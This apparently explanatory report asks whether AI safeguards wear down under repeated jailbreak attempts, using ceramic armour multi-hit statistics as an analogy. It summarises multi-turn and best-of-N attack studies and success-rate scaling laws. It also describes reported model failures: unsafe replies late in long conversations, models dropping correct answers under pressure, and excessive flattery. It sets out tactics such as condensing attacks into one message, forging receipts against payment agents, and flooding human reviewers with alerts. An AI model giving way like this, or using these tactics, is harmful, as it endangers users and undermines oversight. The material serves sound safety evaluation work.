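This is the same calculation as the birthday problem, which asks how likely it is that no two people in a room share a birthday. Repeats come sooner than most people expect. With 100 tiles, the chance that 12 hits all land on different tiles is only about 50%. The table also shows an array of the same area with 25 tiles, each twice as wide.

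| Hits so far | No repeat, 100 tiles | No repeat, 25 tiles | Chance that the next bullet finds a damaged tile, if there are 100 tiles and no repeat so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 90% | 65% | 5% |
| 12 | 50% | 4% | 12% |
| 20 | 13% | under 0.01% | 20% |

The last column shows wear, because each hit makes the next one a little more likely to get through. Armour with a fixed 5.6% chance of failure per shot would also have about a 50% chance of surviving 12 hits. But the thirteenth bullet would still have a 5.6% chance of getting through that armour, compared with 12% for the tiled array.

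This calculation can be too pessimistic about real arrays, because a tile that has been hit may well stop another bullet, as the experiments on cracked and shattered ceramic suggest. It is too optimistic when a hit damages neighbouring tiles or knocks them off the backing, as happened to Zhao's plain array.

It is also too optimistic about edges. De Rosset's fuller method allows for a weak strip around each tile where even the first bullet gets through. If the strips take up a width w out of a tile of width D, each bullet has a (1 − w/D)² chance of missing them, and the formula becomes:

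**P(n) × (1 − w/D)²ⁿ**

Suppose the 100 tiles are each 50 mm wide and lose 5 mm of width to weak edges. Their chance of surviving five hits drops from 90% to about 32%, while the 25 larger tiles, with equally wide weak edges, have a chance of about 39%. After 12 hits the small tiles are again more likely to survive, at 4% against 1%. The best size therefore depends on how many hits a designer expects. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with a weak strip of only 1 mm, where the best width was about 100 mm for five hits and 75 mm for 15 or 20.

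The weak strip also widens as bullets get faster. For the honeycomb armour with 50 mm tiles, Zhao and colleagues estimated that there is no weak strip at 460 metres per second, but that it is 19 mm wide at 550, which is about the fastest impact the armour can stop at the centre of a tile. By their formula, the armour would stop only about 39% of randomly placed first shots at that speed, a weakness that tests aimed only at tile centres would miss.

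### When the shooter can aim

Random fire is a reasonable assumption for fragments from a shell or a long burst from an automatic weapon, but a marksman's shots land closer together. If all the shots fall at random within an area covering four tiles, the chance that no tile is hit twice is 75% after two hits, 38% after three and 9% after four, and a repeat is certain by the fifth. These odds are the same whether the whole array has 100 tiles or 10,000.

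A shooter who can reliably hit the same tile twice needs only two bullets if each tile stops just one. Smaller tiles make this harder, but they also create more joints to aim at, and a bullet that strikes a joint may get through on the first shot. In Zhao's simulations, the plain tiled array was weakest at the gaps between tiles, while the honeycomb version was weakest about 4 mm from the gap because its metal wall strengthened the joint.

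Aim can matter more than damage. If a struck tile still has a 50% chance of stopping a second bullet, then after one hit on the 100-tile array, a random second shot has only a 0.5% chance of getting through, because it will almost certainly hit an undamaged tile. A shot aimed at the damaged tile has a 50% chance, even though the armour is in the same condition.

### When one hit really is the limit

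The claim that a ceramic plate can stop only one hit is wrong for a covered multi-hit plate when the hits are far apart. Watson's cracked plates kept more than 90% of their V50, and Crouch's covered plates outperformed the bare ones through all three shots. The claim is much closer to the truth for a plate without covers or a tile that has come off its backing.

Some plates are meant for one hit, and the qualities that help them stop the first bullet can make them worse at stopping later ones. Rahbek and Johnsen describe a formula for ranking armour ceramics against a single hit. The score rises with hardness and stiffness but falls with the square of fracture toughness, so a ceramic with twice the toughness would get a quarter of the score, although a plate needs toughness to survive several hits. The formula is debatable even for the first hit, since tougher silicon carbide did better in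 the FOI experiments. But a buyer who chose plates by this score would tend to get ones suited to a single hit.

The claim is most plausible when a second bullet lands in the crater left by the first. In the experiments on cracked and shattered tiles, the ceramic stayed in place, so the 3% and 30% losses are weak evidence for how much protection remains where the ceramic is gone.

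## The case that AI safeguards weaken as attacks continue

An AI safeguard can weaken under repeated attacks only if earlier attempts have a lasting effect, as a bullet leaves cracks in a ceramic tile. Most obviously, an attacker's earlier requests and the model's answers remain in the conversation and can affect what the model does next. Memory features, later training and tired human reviewers could carry the effects beyond that conversation.

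### OpenAI's warning about long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

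"Degrade" here describes the model's behaviour, since its weights do not change during a conversation.

The statement was about people in distress, who may not be trying to get around a safeguard, and it included no figures for how quickly the problem develops. But OpenAI can observe a huge number of real conversations, and it had little to gain from admitting a weakness that did not exist.

### How earlier messages could weaken a safeguard

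Language models pick up patterns from the text of a conversation, so a few worked examples in a prompt can teach a model a new task. If a model partly complies with a harmful request, its answer may also act as an example and make further compliance more likely. A history of firm refusals should likewise make another refusal more likely, so the effect of a long conversation would depend on how the model behaved early on.

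Safety instructions may also lose influence as a conversation gets longer. Developers usually put them at the start, so they make up a smaller share of the text with each new message. *SafeMT* (2025), a test of models that handle both images and text, found that harmful replies were generally more common in dialogues with more turns, and that reminders of the safety policy helped. This is consistent with instructions losing influence, but reminders might also help in short conversations. Anthropic reports that safety instructions improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests.

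A classifier can also fail because it sees only part of the exchange. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of 20,000 real conversations with a mental-health chatbot, describes a user who set up a code of shapes and colours for how close they were to harming themselves. Later messages contained only the code. The safety classifier did not react, but the chatbot, which had the explanation in its history, understood and offered crisis resources. The classifier would have missed the same coded message on the first day, so it had not weakened. But a long conversation gives people more opportunities to say things that make sense only in context.

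### Safety by conversation length

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured how often three open models replied safely as a conversation went on. The tests used two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a safety classifier judged every reply.

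For the short conversations, the researchers had each side write two alternative messages at every step and followed all the branches, which gave 2,048 paths per run. Longer conversations have too many branches to follow them all, so for those the researchers followed 2,500 single paths for each model and request.

| Model and request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
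|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The table shows the share of safe replies at each point, which would stay flat if every reply carried the same independent risk of being unsafe. A cumulative attack success rate would rise even if that risk stayed constant. The table is therefore better evidence that safeguards weaken than most multi-turn results are.

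The simulated user saw the replies and could adapt, so the attacker's method still wasn't held fixed. To examine this, Salmani and Lewis had the classifier judge the user's messages too. It rated more of those messages as safe as the conversation went on, even while the replies got worse, so increasingly blatant requests do not explain the decline. Subtler requests might explain it, because looking harmless can make a message more effective.

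The conversations also continued after the first unsafe reply, so the later figures reflect both how easily a model gives in and how rarely it recovers. Salmani and Lewis do not claim that length alone causes the decline, and they tested only two requests on fairly small models.

Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, wrote every user message in advance, so the attacker could not adapt to the model's replies. In each of 500 scenarios, the user describes a serious illness, says they plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for help with medication. Two follow-up messages seek the same help in other words, for example by asking what doctors normally prescribe. Across eight models, 26.4% of first replies were unsafe, compared with 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. Two physicians checked a sample of 400 conversations, and the automated grader's labels matched their final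 labels 94.3% of the time.

Among conversations that began with a safe reply, 24.4% later turned unsafe with Grok 4.3, compared with 96.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

But the follow-ups are different questions from the first one. A general question about how doctors treat an infection is reasonable in a new chat, and many models would answer it. Answering is unsafe here because the user has already said they plan to treat themselves. The models may have failed because they gave too little weight to the earlier messages, which is nearly the opposite of being weakened by them.

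Developers' own reports contain less evidence about the effect of conversation length. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra more robust than earlier models in multi-turn tests, but it reports the results by number of attempts, so they can't show whether a late reply is riskier than an early one. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests, although it handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models. That comparison doesn't show whether either model gets worse as a conversation continues. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier in a conversation than previous models did, which should leave an attacker with fewer concessions to build on.

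### The risk at each turn

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment, can also show how the risk changes during a conversation. The hazard, h(t), is the chance that a conversation fails at turn t if it has not failed before. The chance that it gets through the first t turns is:

**S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))**

The hazard is the chance that a safeguard fails at a given turn if it has held until then. If the hazard is the same number p at every turn, the chance that the safeguard holds through t turns is (1 − p)^t, as for independent attempts. Wear would make the hazard rise from turn to turn.

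A falling hazard is harder to interpret, because conversations in which the safeguard is weakest tend to fail first and drop out. Suppose half of all harmful requests have a 50% chance of succeeding at each turn and the other half have a 2% chance. The average hazard is 26% at the first turn but only about 4% at the sixth among the requests that remain, although each request's chance of success hasn't changed. This effect may explain part of the fall in Jamil and Schmitt's results. Of the 2,915 conversations that began safely, 54% turned unsafe at the second reply, but only 17% of the remaining 1,350 did so at the third.

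*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied survival analysis to 36,951 turns from nine models. Each conversation began with a factual question that the model answered correctly, followed by up to eight messages that tried to change its answer, for example by citing experts or making emotional appeals. An abrupt change from one message to the next sharply raised the risk that the model would abandon its correct answer. Change that built up over the whole conversation seemed to lower that risk, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that models adapt.

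Part of that protective effect may come from the method, since a conversation has to last several turns without failing to accumulate much change. The paper also reports that conversations in the top quarter for accumulated change typically failed after 4.2 rounds, while low-risk ones lasted 7.8 or more, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect. A model that abandons a correct answer under pressure also will not necessarily abandon a refusal.

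The shape of the hazard also varies between models. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) used a simulated test of patience, in which a model could keep waiting or give in and eat at any minute. GPT-4o-mini's hazard stayed low and nearly flat, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly failed in the first two or three minutes. Llama-3.1-8B's hazard peaked early and rose again between minutes 14 and 19. A late rise most resembles wear, because it appears even though the weakest runs have already failed. However, the test involved no harmful requests.

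Developers can slow the decline by training models on multi-turn safety. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) did this with small image-and-text models and tracked each dialogue until the first unsafe reply, for up to ten turns. The trained models lasted longer than the versions without this training, which failed quickly, often with fewer than half of their dialogues still safe.

### Would separate tries work just as well?

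Multi-turn attacks usually succeed more often than single messages. When Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models for Cisco, single-turn success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% and multi-turn rates from 7.89% to 88.30%, according to eSecurity Planet's *Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Ongoing Weaknesses Across Frontier AI Models*. But an attacker who sends several messages also gets several chances, so to show that safeguards weaken, a multi-turn attack has to succeed more often than the same number of separate attempts.

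In *AutoAdv* (2025), an automated attacker succeeded 35% of the time with a single message and 86% of the time over five turns. The paper attributes the difference partly to long interactions that "erode the target model's defensive mechanisms". But even without erosion, five independent tries with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time (1 − 0.65⁵).

The 88% is an upper limit, because requests differ in difficulty. If 35% of the requests always worked and the rest never did, five tries would still succeed only 35% of the time. The real figure for five retries lies between 35% and 88%, so conversation could have contributed a lot to the 86% or nothing.

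In a more direct comparison, *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Think* (Yang et al., 2025) found that automated multi-turn attacks were roughly equivalent to resampling single-turn attacks several times, after accounting for what an attacker learns from refusals. If that holds generally, most of the multi-turn advantage comes from extra attempts and what the attacker learns from them, and the safeguard itself hardly changes.

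Later work also found that an attack's success depends heavily on the number of tries. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five multi-turn attack methods against four models, first with up to 50 interactions and then with at most 10. The lower limit reduced the success rates of three methods by 12 to 36 percentage points and changed those of the other two by less than 8. This shows that many published success rates depend on the attacker's budget. The comparison did not include single-message retries, so it does not show how much of the remaining success is due to the conversation. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) found that adding turns generally lowered the attacker's success per query.

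The conversation itself still seems to have some effect. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) made the target model deterministic, so that the same input always produced the same reply. Multi-turn attacks still caused many more failures, which could not have come from repeating an unchanged prompt until it happened to work. They could have come from new wording, which gives the attacker another chance even against a deterministic model.

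Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, replayed only the later messages of successful multi-turn attacks in a new chat. On average, about half of the messages were enough to get as far as the full attack. The earlier messages had helped the attacker find a route, but the attack did not depend on their effect on the model. The later half usually included more than one message, though, so some of the history did matter.

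The parts of a conversation's history that help an attack may also work in a single message. *M2S* (2025) condensed multi-turn attacks into single messages, and some of these succeeded more often than the original conversations, by up to 17.5 percentage points. An attacker who can do this has written a better prompt and doesn't need earlier attempts to weaken the safeguard.

An average increase in successful attacks can also come mostly from one kind of attack. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed attacks on AI agents that make payments and counted the transfers the agents should not have made. Attacks that relied on forged receipts succeeded in 112 of 2,183 multi-turn replays and 1 of 2,184 single-turn ones. Other kinds of attack showed little or no difference. If longer conversations weakened safeguards in general, most kinds of attack should have succeeded more often in multi-turn replays. The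 content of the earlier messages seems to matter more than their number.

### A new chat clears the damage

A new chat contains nothing from the old one, so the attacker faces a safeguard that earlier attempts have not weakened. A cracked ceramic tile stays cracked for the next bullet, whoever fires it. A weakened conversation also has no effect on other users' chats.

This makes wear within a conversation easier to deal with than wear in a plate. A developer can repeat the safety instructions, limit the length of a chat or check the whole exchange again. Attackers can use whichever is easier, one long chat or a series of new ones, so a developer who guards against one still has to guard against the other.

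Resetting a conversation helps people least when they don't want to reset it. A person in distress may stay in one conversation for weeks because it feels like a relationship. ChatGPT suggests breaks during very long sessions, but the history remains if the user returns to the same chat.

OpenAI has since reported progress on this problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* cites the company's figure of over 95% reliability in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by a further 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of possible harm to others. The company does not give the starting rates, so it is unclear how many failures remain.

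### Memory between chats

If an attacker persuades a model to accept a false claim, such as that the user is a doctor, a service with a memory feature may store the claim and carry it into the next chat. This would be closer to a crack in a tile, since the claim would persist across new chats until the stored memory was deleted. Safeguards could plausibly weaken this way, but a test would have to compare the same request with and without the stored claim.

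Memory can also strengthen a safeguard. OpenAI now uses a separate model to write short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs. It keeps them for a limited time and uses them only where there is a serious concern. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant across several conversations, safe responses rose by 52% where the user might hurt somebody else and by 39% where the risk was suicide or self-harm. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and a mistake in one could carry over into a user's later chats.

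So the same feature can help an attacker or expose one, depending on what the service stores. OpenAI's published gains concern people at risk of harming themselves or others. The company says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where determined jailbreakers are a bigger worry.

### Damage to the weights

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, is the closest equivalent to cracking a ceramic tile because it changes the model's weights, and the change lasts through every new chat. It is well established that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples removed much of its tendency to refuse. Harmless training data also weakened the safeguards, though less.

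But fine-tuning differs from repeated jailbreak attempts because it requires access to the weights or to a developer's training service. It is more like tampering with an armour plate in the workshop than shooting at it. The damage also stays in the fine-tuned copy, and other customers still use the original model with its refusals intact.

Repeated attacks could weaken the shared model's safeguards if the developer later trained it on user conversations. Suppose some attackers get harmful answers and rate them highly. If the developer trained on those ratings without careful filtering, the next version might give such answers more readily to everyone. Starting a new chat would not undo the change, which would last until the developer noticed and retrained the model or went back to an older one.

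User feedback can weaken a trained behaviour in the model that everyone uses, even without an attack. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. This does not show that jailbreak attempts have the same effect, and developers can also use those attempts to train the model on what to refuse.

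### Reviewers with limited attention

Repeated attacks also affect human reviewers, who get tired as their queues fill up. OpenAI says a small team reviews users' possible plans to harm others. Suppose such a team can read 200 cases a day with care. If attackers trigger 400 alerts in a day, the reviewers must either spend half as long on each case or leave half of them for later. The model and its classifiers would be as strong as before, but more of the dangerous users would keep their accounts for longer.

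False alarms can make reviewers miss violations even when they have enough time. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for target objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers could likewise miss more violations if a flood of false alarms made violations rare in the queue. A surge of real attacks might not have this effect, since violations would then be common.

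These results make reviewer fatigue plausible but do not measure it, because searching images in a laboratory differs from judging conversations. If reviewers do tire, one attacker's alerts would use up attention that the team needs for another's, much as a hit on one tile can loosen its neighbours. Damage to a conversation cannot spread to other conversations in this way. Until the reviewers rested or the company hired more of them, even a first-time attacker would face a weaker safeguard.

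## The case that each attempt is a fresh draw against an unchanged safeguard

An attacker who opens a new chat for every attempt may face the same safeguard each time. The thousandth attempt then has the same odds as the first, and the cumulative success rate rises only because the attacker makes more attempts.

On this view, the developer has no damage to repair, so resting or resetting the system would achieve nothing. The developer can improve protection only by making each attempt less likely to succeed or by limiting the number of attempts.

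### Why the same request can get different answers

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero the software always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings it picks unlikely ones more often. Because of this randomness, a model that almost always opens with a refusal will sometimes open differently, and the rest of the reply builds on that opening.

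Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, repeated harmful requests unchanged up to 500 times. At temperature zero, this hardly raised the success rate for text requests. They also sent randomly altered copies of each request at temperature 1. GPT-4o answered 56% of the requests within 500 of these attempts, about 22 times the share it answered when requests were repeated unchanged at the same temperature. So most of the randomness that helped the attacks came from the wording. The reply still depended partly on chance, because a prompt that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time.

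A classifier that screens requests normally gives the same text the same score, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a blocked request. Attempts are fresh draws against such a classifier only if the wording changes. Against a classifier that screens replies, even an identical request can be a fresh draw, because the replies vary.

### Tests that repeat the same request

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, on 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, collecting five answers to each prompt in one run and 150 in another. The share of unsafe answers was 7.50% in the short run and 7.54% in the long one, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554. A second small model, Gemma 3n E4B, gave unsafe answers 0.63% of the time in both runs, while the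 number of such prompts rose from 84 to 290.

This result is expected if the odds stay the same from one attempt to the next. If earlier attempts had made later ones easier, the average over 150 answers should have been higher than the average over five. Both averages are rough, because the AI judge agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of 200 answers. The comparison between them is more reliable, since the same kind of judging error should affect both runs.

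The result isn't surprising, because the model and its settings stayed fixed and nothing in the set-up could wear down. It is still a useful check, because someone who saw only that the number of failing prompts had doubled might have concluded that the model was getting weaker.

In a related method, reliability engineers expose electronics to higher heat, voltage or vibration so that faults appear sooner. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, adapts this method to language models by asking the same question many times, sometimes at a higher temperature setting. Heat and vibration can wear out a component, but Broadwater's method assumes that repeated questions don't wear down the model. It treats each answer as a separate trial, so the repetition only speeds up the collection of evidence.

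In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), the estimated failure rate starts near zero, climbs as the number of samples grows, and then levels off. If failures are rare, the first few samples will usually contain none, so the estimate tends to start too low and catch up later. Graphs of this pattern are easy to misread as showing a safeguard that weakens and then settles. In the paper, "cumulative" refers to pooling more samples from one fixed set-up, not to a change over time.

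In the October 2026 test of Llama 2-7B by Nguyen and colleagues at the University of Oldenburg, the measured success rate depended heavily on the judge. A crude keyword check gave 100%, a classifier trained on human preferences gave 80%, and a stricter AI judge gave 50%. The stricter judge checks whether the reply refuses and, if it doesn't, rates how specific and convincing it is.

Even a good judge can count many false successes when each request is tried many times. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge wrongly flagging 1% of harmless answers would count about 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 tries each, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. After 100 tries, the figure would be about 63%. The stricter judge's error rate is unknown, so the 50% success rate measured with it could include many false alarms. The informal reading by hand gave a similar figure, which suggests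 that most of the successes were real, but the reader had no fixed criteria.

An unchanged safeguard can explain why the model complied with none of the requests when asked once but with half of them within 100 tries. Suppose every request had a 0.7% chance of success per attempt. One pass through 50 requests would then have about a 70% chance of producing no harmful answers, and 100 passes would produce at least one harmful answer for about half of the requests.

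Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiment once, on 50 requests, and do not claim statistical significance. They suspect that safety training makes harmful answers unlikely without ruling them out, but call this a hypothesis because some of the extra successes could be incoherent text that the judge misclassified. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so its failure rate is weak evidence about current models protected by classifiers. The arithmetic applies to any model with a nonzero chance of failing, but a newer one might need far more attempts to reach the same total.

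### Requests with different odds

In another of the Oldenburg experiments, the researchers tested one attack on a small model called Vicuna. The attack succeeded on 32% of requests when the model gave one answer to each, and on 66% when it gave five. If every request had a 32% chance of success each time, the attack would have succeeded on about 85% of requests with five answers. The most likely reason for the shortfall is that some requests were much harder than others.

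A simple case shows how much this matters. Suppose half of all harmful requests have a 2% chance of success on each attempt and the other half have no chance at all. The average on the first attempt is 1%, the same as if every request had a 1% chance. The totals then drift apart:

| Attempts on each request | Cumulative rate if every request has p = 1% | Cumulative rate if half have p = 2% and half p = 0 | In the mixed case, success rate of the next attempt on unanswered requests |
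|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0.99% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 0.90% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 31.8% | 0.53% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.4% | 0.23% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 49.9% | under 0.01% |

After 100 attempts, the mixed set has reached 43% and will never pass 50%, while the uniform set has reached 63%. Although no safeguard has improved, the last column falls from about 1% to 0.23% because the easier requests drop out first, as the weakest conversations do.

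As long as each request's odds stay fixed, this last rate can only fall or stay level. If it rose while the attack and the judge stayed the same, unequal odds could not explain the rise, and wear would be a possible cause. But unequal odds can also hide wear, because the rate could stay level if the safeguard weakened slowly while the easy requests dropped out.

Unequal odds also affect per-attempt rates calculated from cumulative ones. For example, the figure of roughly 0.6% per attempt for prompt injection against GPT-6 Astra holds only if every case has the same odds. If the odds are fixed but differ between cases, the average success rate on the first attempt must be higher.

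Real requests seem to differ this much. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested 876 harmful prompts on Llama 3.1 8B under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, the number that fixes the software's random choices. The model made the same decision every time on 68% of the prompts and changed it at least once on the other 32%. Some of those changes were only between refusing and partly complying. With a different AI judge, the share of prompts on which the decision changed was 27%.

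The odds of an unsafe answer also depend on the content of the request. Broadwater and Broadwater took the 4,923 prompts that had produced no unsafe answer in five tries and trained a program to predict which would fail later. Of the tenth it ranked riskiest, 40.8% failed in the longer run of 150 answers, compared with 16.0% of the whole group. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed worked almost as well. A developer could use this to focus limited testing on the requests most likely to have hidden failures.

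Showing that a request has no chance of success is much harder. A request that fails 100 times in a row could still have a success rate of almost 3% per attempt, at the usual 95% confidence level. In the table's mixed case, a tester would need far more than 100 attempts on a single request to tell which half it belonged to.

### From a hundred attempts to ten thousand

A developer may be able to run only 100 or 1,000 test attempts per request, while a determined attacker with an automated tool can make many more. Researchers have therefore looked for a formula that predicts the cumulative rate at large N from a smaller test. They disagree about the shape of the curve because they disagree about how many requests have very low odds of success on a single attempt.

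Hughes and colleagues reported in 2024 that the curve roughly followed a power law:

**−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)**

The numbers a and b are fitted to each model. Once attackers have got answers to most requests, the left side of the formula is close to the share of requests still unanswered. If b is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves this share, whether the attacker goes from 100 attempts to 1,000 or from 1,000 to 10,000. Hughes and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to forecast success rates at up to 10,000. The forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average and tended to be too low for the models that were easiest to break.

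The power law was puzzling because the chance that any one request remains unanswered should fall exponentially, by the same fraction with every attempt, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and found that individual requests did follow the exponential curve. The average across requests fell more slowly because a few requests had a tiny chance of being answered on each attempt.

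After N attempts, the attacker has probably got answers to the requests whose odds of success per attempt are well above 1 in N. Those that remain mostly have odds below about 1 in N. If the share of requests with odds below x is proportional to x^b, then the unanswered share after N attempts is roughly proportional to N^(−b), which is a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also explained an exception. Llama 3 8B's success rate rose faster than any power law because every request succeeded within the budget of attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average down.

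Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method. They assume that the odds of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape, and α controls how many requests have odds near zero. For large N the unanswered share then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). A tester who has measured the rate at n attempts can extend it to N:

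**ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α**

If attackers get answers to half of the requests in 100 attempts, and α is 0.4, the formula predicts about 80% after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this with 159 harmful requests, three attack methods, two models and two AI judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which applies the fixed-odds formula to each request's observed success rate, was off by 12.04 points. Its predictions were too low in 11 of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, because it treats any request that fails all 100 attempts as impossible. In one case it predicted 77.2% when the true rate was 92.6%.

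The number of attempts can also change which attack looks more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on single attempts but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. This happened because the two methods' chances of success varied differently across the requests, not because the model had become weaker against the first method.

The Beta distribution does not always fit. When *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the method to another set of results, a large share of the requests had never succeeded in 100 draws. A Beta distribution has no group of requests with odds of exactly zero, so the paper added one, as in the two-group example. A single Beta curve also could not represent the remaining requests, because some succeeded on almost every draw and others only rarely.

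Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, describe a different departure from the power law. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of failure, the power law eventually gives way to an exponential fall, and the unanswered share becomes roughly:

**C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)**

C and ν set the power-law part, and μ depends on the minimum chance. If that minimum is zero, μ is also zero and the power law continues. Halder and colleagues saw the faster fall when they used a strong attack on a weak model, Llama-3.2-3B. A stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law under attack. They conclude that a strong attack on a weak model leaves no request almost perfectly safe.

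In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both shapes. In this model, each request has a basic level of safety, and each random variation of its wording adds a barrier that may be high or low. Five numbers describe the whole set of requests: the average and spread of the basic safety level, the average and spread of how much the variations help, and the correlation between the two. The model produces fewer extremely hard requests than a power law needs, so the exponent changes and the unanswered share falls faster as N grows.

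These shapes can agree about a small test and then diverge. Suppose attackers have got answers to half of the requests after 100 attempts:

| How the curve continues | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with an exponent of 0.4 | 80% | 92% |
| The exponent starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.25 with each tenfold increase in attempts | 85% | 97% |
| Power law, but every request has at least a 0.1% chance per attempt | 92% | over 99.9% |
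| Power law, but a fifth of the requests can never succeed | 68% | 75% |

To compare the shapes on real data, Biroli gave 400 harmful requests to two small Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The fit used up to 100 variations of each request, with 300 answers to each variation. In a separate run with 10,000 variations and one answer each, the five-number model's forecasts of the unanswered share were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average for both Qwen models. Feng's Beta method was off by about 1.7 for the smaller one and 1.9 for the larger. For the larger one, the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000, which is hard to explain with a fixed power law.

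Biroli argues that the exponential fall may come from the size of the test set. One of the 400 requests must be the hardest, and once attackers have got answers to nearly all the others, the curve depends mainly on that one. A single request with fixed odds always gives an exponential curve. When Biroli took random subsets of the 400, the smaller subsets switched to the exponential sooner, as expected under this explanation. This does not prove that Halder and colleagues are wrong about their own data, since a strong enough attack could give every request a real minimum chance of being answered.

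The judge's errors can also create a false minimum success rate. Biroli used two AI judges on the same answers from the smaller model. One flagged 4.4% of them as unsafe and the other 0.3%. A manual check of 500 answers suggested that 14% of the answers flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the second. On the 20 hardest requests, the first judge wrongly flagged about 1.4% of answers. At that rate, it would report at least one success in about three out of four runs of 100 attempts, even if the model refused every time. A curve based on its verdicts would show the safeguard eventually failing on every request, when it might never fail on some of them.

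The five-number model did well with each judge and when Biroli counted only answers that both had flagged, but the evidence for it is limited. The main comparisons used small open language models and English requests. Most variations added random noise directly to the language model's internal representation of the prompt, which users of a commercial service cannot do. A smaller test with altered text supported the same general form, though with different numbers.

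The choice of curve also matters less when most requests never succeed. In another test with 200 requests, 86 had produced no success after 1,950 attempts by the stricter judge's count, and all the methods forecast the unanswered share to within about 10%. Developers of well-protected models may have too few successes to tell which curve is right, and little reason to trust any curve far beyond the number of attempts they tested.

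In all of these curves, each request has the same odds of success on every attempt, so none of them requires the safeguard to wear. The dispute is over how those odds vary between requests. A good fit is not evidence that a deployed safeguard never wears, because the researchers sampled from fixed models, which could not wear.

### Attackers who adapt and systems that keep state

These experiments vary prompts at random, regardless of earlier refusals. A real attacker can notice what nearly worked, change the next prompt and keep the best one. Suppose an attacker finds a prompt that works 20% of the time, like those Hughes and colleagues retested. Five more tries with it have about a 67% chance of producing another harmful answer, however many attempts it took to find. Biroli states that the five-number model doesn't cover attacks that revise each prompt based on the last result.

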